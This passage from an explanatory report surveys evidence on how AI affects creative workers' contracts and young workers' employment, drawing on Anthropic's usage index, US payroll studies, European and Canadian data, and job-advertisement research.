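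Artists and AI companies also disagree about whether the companies may train on artists' work without permission. American courts weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. The fall in human artists' sales on the stock-image site supports the artists on that factor, but Goldberg and Lam also found that AI images differ in substance from the originals, which helps the companies.

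Screenwriters and actors have won more direct protection through their unions. Their 2023 contracts with the studios ran until May 2026 for writers and June 2026 for actors, so protections on new productions depend on what the successor agreements kept. Under the 2023 writers' contract, AI could not count as a writer, and a script it had produced could not reduce a human writer's credit. Studios had to tell writers if material they were given came from AI. Studios could not require writers to use AI, but writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed.

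The actors' contract required consent and payment for a digital replica of a performer. If a studio made the replica while employing an actor on a film, it had to pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked. The contract gave actors much less protection against invented performers who resembled nobody in particular, because the studio only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

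None of these AI terms required a studio to make a film with a particular number of people. The writers came closest with a separate rule that set a minimum of three to six writers for many television series, depending on the number of episodes. That minimum applies whatever AI can do, as long as the studio makes the series under a union contract. Freelance illustrators and translators generally have no such contract, so their clients can replace them without negotiating.

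## AI usage records and the jobs of young workers

Freelancers and film crews make up a small part of the workforce. For a broader view, researchers use AI companies' usage logs, which show whether people hand tasks over to AI or work on them with it. They also use ordinary employers' payroll records, which show which groups of workers have gained or lost jobs. The clearest change so far is in the United States, where firms are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs in which AI could do much of the work.

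### How Anthropic sorts conversations

One of the most detailed public records of AI use is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic began publishing in February 2025. An AI model reads a sample of conversations with Claude, matches each to a task in the government database that lists the art director's duties, and assigns it to one of five types of interaction. These types have stayed the same since the first report (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows how the model would probably sort an art director's conversations.

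| Type | Anthropic's label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | She asks for a translation of a brochure and uses what comes back |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude programs a web banner and she reports each error until it works |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | She and Claude develop a slogan over several drafts |
| Learning | Augmentation | She asks why some colours print badly |
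| Validation | Augmentation | She writes the text herself and asks Claude to check it |

A feedback loop is hard to distinguish from task iteration. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a feedback loop in which a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If the art director asked for a more casual slogan, the same kind of request could easily count as task iteration, and so as augmentation.

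In Anthropic's first report, automation made up 43 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, the version for the general public, and augmentation 57 per cent. By the September 2025 report, directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. Total automation rose only to about 49 per cent, so feedback loops, the other kind of automation, must have fallen from about 16 to 10 per cent. Claude may have got more tasks right the first time, or people may have checked its work less.

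The split has since moved back a little toward augmentation, which again accounted for just over half of conversations in Anthropic's January 2026 report and rose slightly further in February (Anthropic, 2026). The June 2026 report focuses on other measures because Claude increasingly does long tasks that chat transcripts don't fully capture.

This reversal could have happened without people taking work back from AI. Many casual users joined in early 2026, and people with long tasks to delegate may have moved from the chat service to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The index also gives every conversation equal weight, whether it is a one-line translation or a week's project.

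Businesses that build Claude into their own software use a programming interface instead of the chat window. Automation made up 77 per cent of use through this interface in the September 2025 report, and it still dominated in January 2026. Much of the gap with chat use comes from the technology, because when a program sends Claude 10,000 customer emails to sort, nobody is at a keyboard to discuss them. An employee may check the results afterwards, but Anthropic has no record of it.

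### Why the labels can mislead

Anthropic counts work as augmentation if a person and Claude go back and forth, whether or not the person improves the result. A person who delegates a task can still be in charge of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the significant decisions in each session and labelled who had made each one. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work.

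One of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. She tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, and notices that it mishandles a case at the end of the month. Claude writes all the code, so this might well count as automation in the index, but the accountant does the directional work.

People who knew more about a task delegated more of it. Each instruction from an expert led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to succeed by Anthropic's strictest measure. Most of that advantage came with a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little more.

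These figures probably overstate how much people decide. The classifier gives every planning decision equal weight, so choosing what to build counts the same as choosing what to test first. The study also leaves out the many sessions that run without a person. Even in the sessions it covers, Claude made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions.

A collaborative conversation with AI can still take work away from someone. When people write a blog post or article in Claude's chat products, they typically go through 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the typical session that produces one contains a single instruction. Anthropic would tend to label the first augmentation and the second automation, but if either replaces a $200 commission, a freelance writer loses $200. When an art director improves layouts with Claude, the conversation augments her work and may automate the work of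 the junior designer who used to draw them.

Claude's users seem to think junior colleagues' jobs are at greater risk than their own. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. A tenth of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, while more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent. The respondents are far from typical workers, since about 30 per cent work in computing or mathematics and 23 per cent are managers. They may also be wrong about their colleagues, and employers' records can help check their estimates.

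### Young workers on American payrolls

ADP handles payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

Their main measure estimates what language models could do, which is more than people use them for. Anthropic points out that, by this measure, models could do or speed up 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations.

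Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The gap between the exposed jobs and where they would have been if they had kept pace is:

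1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

This gap of 19 per cent is the study's headline figure, and older workers had no comparable gap. It arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before.

A gap like this could arise without AI if, for example, young programmers mostly worked for struggling software firms while young cleaners worked for hotels that were doing well. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. Cutting all of a firm's jobs by a tenth wouldn't affect this comparison, but cutting only its programmers would.

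| Comparison for workers aged 22 to 25 | Shortfall in exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups against the other three | 19 per cent |
| Most exposed group against the least exposed | 18 percentage points |
| The same, allowing for each occupation's share of graduates | 9 percentage points |
| Most exposed group against the least, within firms | About 7 per cent |
| Second most exposed group against the least, within firms | About 10 per cent |

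The within-firm gaps are roughly half the size of the headline figure. They also changed more than the raw figures when the researchers improved their data. In samples of larger firms only, the gap for the most exposed group could be due to chance. But comparing jobs within a firm may also remove some of AI's effect. If a firm buys AI and then hires fewer juniors of every kind, the comparison leaves out the part of the cut that all its jobs share.

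By the study's new measure, the shortfall has grown by 4 percentage points, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent. Earlier versions reported shortfalls of 13 and then 16 per cent, but those came from within-firm comparisons, so measuring the growth from 13 per cent would overstate it.

### Losses where AI use looks like automation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Anthropic Economic Index to test whether the type of AI use mattered. They compared each occupation's employment growth with the total amount of Claude use for its tasks and the shares of that use that were automation and augmentation. For workers aged 22 to 25, growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automation score was one standard deviation higher. The link weakened with age and nearly disappeared for workers over 40. Augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment, but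 it was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Newer releases of the index gave similar results.

This is the best evidence that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters for jobs, though the labels are crude. But it compares occupations that differ in many ways besides how people use Claude. In the newer data, customer service representatives and accountants are among those with the most automation, while chief executives and marketing managers are among those with the most augmentation. The index also records what people ask Claude to do, not who they are, so if a shop owner asks Claude to do her accounts, that counts towards accountants' automation score.

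The pattern fits the idea that people keep directional work, since managing a company or its marketing is largely directional. But few 23-year-olds are chief executives, so these occupations provide little evidence about whether AI gives young people a chance to direct.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer the related explanation that AI may replace codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, and complement tacit knowledge, which they pick up through experience. Occupations that rely more on codified knowledge had slower growth among young workers, but this link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the share of graduates. The link between tacit knowledge and faster growth among experienced workers was more robust.

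### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists quickly challenged the first version of the study, blaming interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, so they hire less. But rates affect some occupations more than others, and builders, who depend heavily on borrowing, are not very exposed to AI. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changed the gap. That measure of sensitivity is based on earlier rate rises and may not capture how the 2022 rise affected office jobs. Still, the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

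Over-hiring explains more. Firms took on many people in exposed jobs during the pandemic, and from mid-2020 those jobs began to lose ground. Compared with the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones followed this path:

| Period | Change in relative position |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 to mid-2020 | Up about 13 percentage points |
| Mid-2020 to late 2022 | Down about 13 points, back to the earlier level |
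| Late 2022 to June 2026 | Down roughly another 17 points |

The decline therefore began more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused the early part. But if firms had only been correcting their over-hiring, the fall should have stopped around the end of 2022. Instead it continued for more than three years. Excluding computing occupations or technology firms, where over-hiring was notorious, makes little difference to the result.

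The gap in hiring opened soon after 2022, when few firms had had time to reorganise their work around chatbots, which is one reason to doubt that AI caused it. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Alternatively, something else may have started the decline and AI may have prolonged it.

Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups. Something besides AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing knowledge that people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, so education can't be the whole explanation.

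ADP's customers may not be typical either. The researchers checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind their employment in the least exposed jobs by 13 percentage points in the ADP data and by only 2 in the survey, and the 2-point gap could be chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The evidence for a gap is much stronger in these industries than in the economy as a whole.

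### Denmark, France and Canada

Danish records seem to contradict the American ones. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on their pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time.

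The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could take over whole projects. The workers surveyed already had jobs, so their answers might not show a fall in hiring. For example, a Copenhagen accounting firm could stop recruiting graduates while keeping all its existing staff on the same pay and hours.

*Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, the Banque de France, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring for office jobs. It also links exposure to remote work, since jobs that people can do from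 home tend to be easier to automate.

But fewer French workers are also leaving their jobs, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. Suppose a company with 100 employees used to hire 15 people a year and lose 15, and now hires 10 and loses 10. It still employs 100, so a study of total employment alone would show no change, but there are five fewer openings a year for people starting out.

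Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy was part of the problem. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies from the United States and Britain that do find less hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

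Unemployment figures can miss this kind of change. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, found no relative rise in unemployment among Americans whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates, according to Fortune (2026). But US surveys record unemployed people's occupations by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as an accountant isn't counted as an unemployed accountant.

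### Job advertisements

*Displacement or Complementarity?* (2025), by Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia, compared American job advertisements before and after ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for jobs made up of structured, repetitive tasks fell by about 13 per cent, while those for more analytical, technical or creative work rose by about 20 per cent.

This is the most hopeful finding for creative workers, but "creative" here describes a whole job. A graphic designer's job counts as creative even if most of it is carrying out other people's briefs, and freelancers in design have lost work. Most advertisements don't specify who will decide what the work is for.

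Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that AI leads employers to post more openings but with less intention of filling them. If this is more common for analytical jobs, a rise in advertisements for them would overstate the rise in hiring.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, combined job advertisements with online résumés. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it advertised for someone to introduce the technology. From early 2023, the number of junior staff at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because hiring slowed, while the number of senior staff kept rising. Firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways and might have hired fewer juniors anyway.

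*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) also used profiles and job advertisements, but found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because *The Broken Ladder* identifies juniors by the seniority of their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify them by age.

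### Why firms might want fewer but more expert juniors

AI could change which juniors firms hire as well as how many. The reasoning is close to Autor and Thompson's, whose model of expertise depends on which tasks machines remove from a job. Suppose a junior spends half her time on routine work and half on work that takes judgement, such as deciding which customers' complaints are serious. A firm can hire an ordinary graduate for $50,000 a year or an unusually able one for $80,000. The table gives invented figures for the value of each graduate's work.

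| | Ordinary junior | Expert junior |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $40,000 routine + $20,000 judgement: gain of $10,000 | $40,000 routine + $45,000 judgement: gain of $5,000 |
| AI automates the routine work | $40,000 judgement: loss of $10,000 | $90,000 judgement: gain of $10,000 |
| AI helps with the judgement | $40,000 routine + $40,000 judgement: gain of $30,000 | $40,000 routine + $50,000 judgement: gain of $10,000 |

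Before AI, the firm prefers ordinary juniors. If AI takes over the routine half of the job, every junior can spend all her time on judgement, and only the expert is worth her salary. The firm also needs fewer people unless it finds more judgement work to do. If AI instead helps ordinary juniors judge almost as well as experts, the firm has no reason to pay an expert $80,000, and the job opens up to people with less training.

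The calculation leaves out the future value of training. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo argue that juniors have traditionally received training in exchange for routine work at low wages. When AI does that work, a firm that trains an ordinary graduate loses money at first, and the graduate may leave for a competitor once she is worth more.

Anthropic's hiring fits the automation case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) reports the study's findings that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, and that about a third of machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

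Anthropic tripled in size over the past year, though, so the number of junior jobs may have changed much less than the share. If technical hiring also tripled, 9 per cent of the new total would be the same number of juniors as 27 per cent of the old total. Anthropic is also an unusual employer with an interest in showing what its product can do. The 58 companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also described reduced hiring and few layoffs, but they were all Anthropic customers.

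Pay offers a broader test of whether firms are choosing fewer but more expert juniors. If they are, starting salaries should rise in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and young people's starting pay. Young software developers' pay did grow somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT appeared, as the theory predicts, but that gap has since narrowed. The data cover only base salaries, so they would miss larger bonuses or share awards. Firms may also be slow to adjust salaries. For now, the fall in junior hiring is well documented in some industries, but the idea that those hired are more expert is mostly a prediction.

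### Signs that AI was replacing judgement

A fall in junior jobs could mean that AI does the work juniors used to do, while seniors still decide what that work should be. If AI were also taking over those decisions, other figures should change too.

| Evidence | If AI replaces junior execution | If AI replaces judgement | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers' jobs in exposed occupations | Stable or growing | Falling | Stable or growing |
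| Pay for experience | Stable or rising | Falling | Little change in base pay |
| AI's share of planning decisions | Low | High and rising | About 30 per cent in Claude Code |
| Demand for people to direct and review AI | Rising as AI does more | Falling as AI does more | Rising at Anthropic |

The first row contains the strongest evidence. In the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent between late 2022 and June 2026. If AI had been replacing experienced people's judgement on a large scale, firms would probably not have employed more of these workers.

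The last row is the opposite of what we would expect if people were becoming unnecessary. By August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Human attention is therefore the bottleneck, although an agent would wait just as long for someone who only clicked "approve".

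The age pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because firms have cut jobs mainly by hiring less, which reduces employment most among young workers regardless of what work AI can do. Suppose new hires make up 40 per cent of a firm's 22- to 25-year-olds each year but only 10 per cent of its 45-year-olds. If the firm cuts all hiring by a quarter, it will have 10 per cent fewer young workers after a year and 2.5 per cent fewer older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their data, though, firms reduced hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than this effect would explain. Similar gaps between more and less exposed jobs also appear among 18- to 21-year-olds, even though at that age the less exposed jobs depend on new hires too.

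A few results hint that experience is losing value. On Upwork, freelancers' credentials and reputations have become less important in the work most exposed to AI. Among employees who stayed at the same firm, base pay after inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs, for both older and young workers. The difference was small, and slower raises could have many causes.

If firms no longer needed senior staff's judgement, they might still keep them, because dismissals are expensive and unpopular. The change would then appear first as lower starting pay for experienced recruits. So far, though, starting pay for older recruits has risen slightly faster in AI-exposed jobs than in others.
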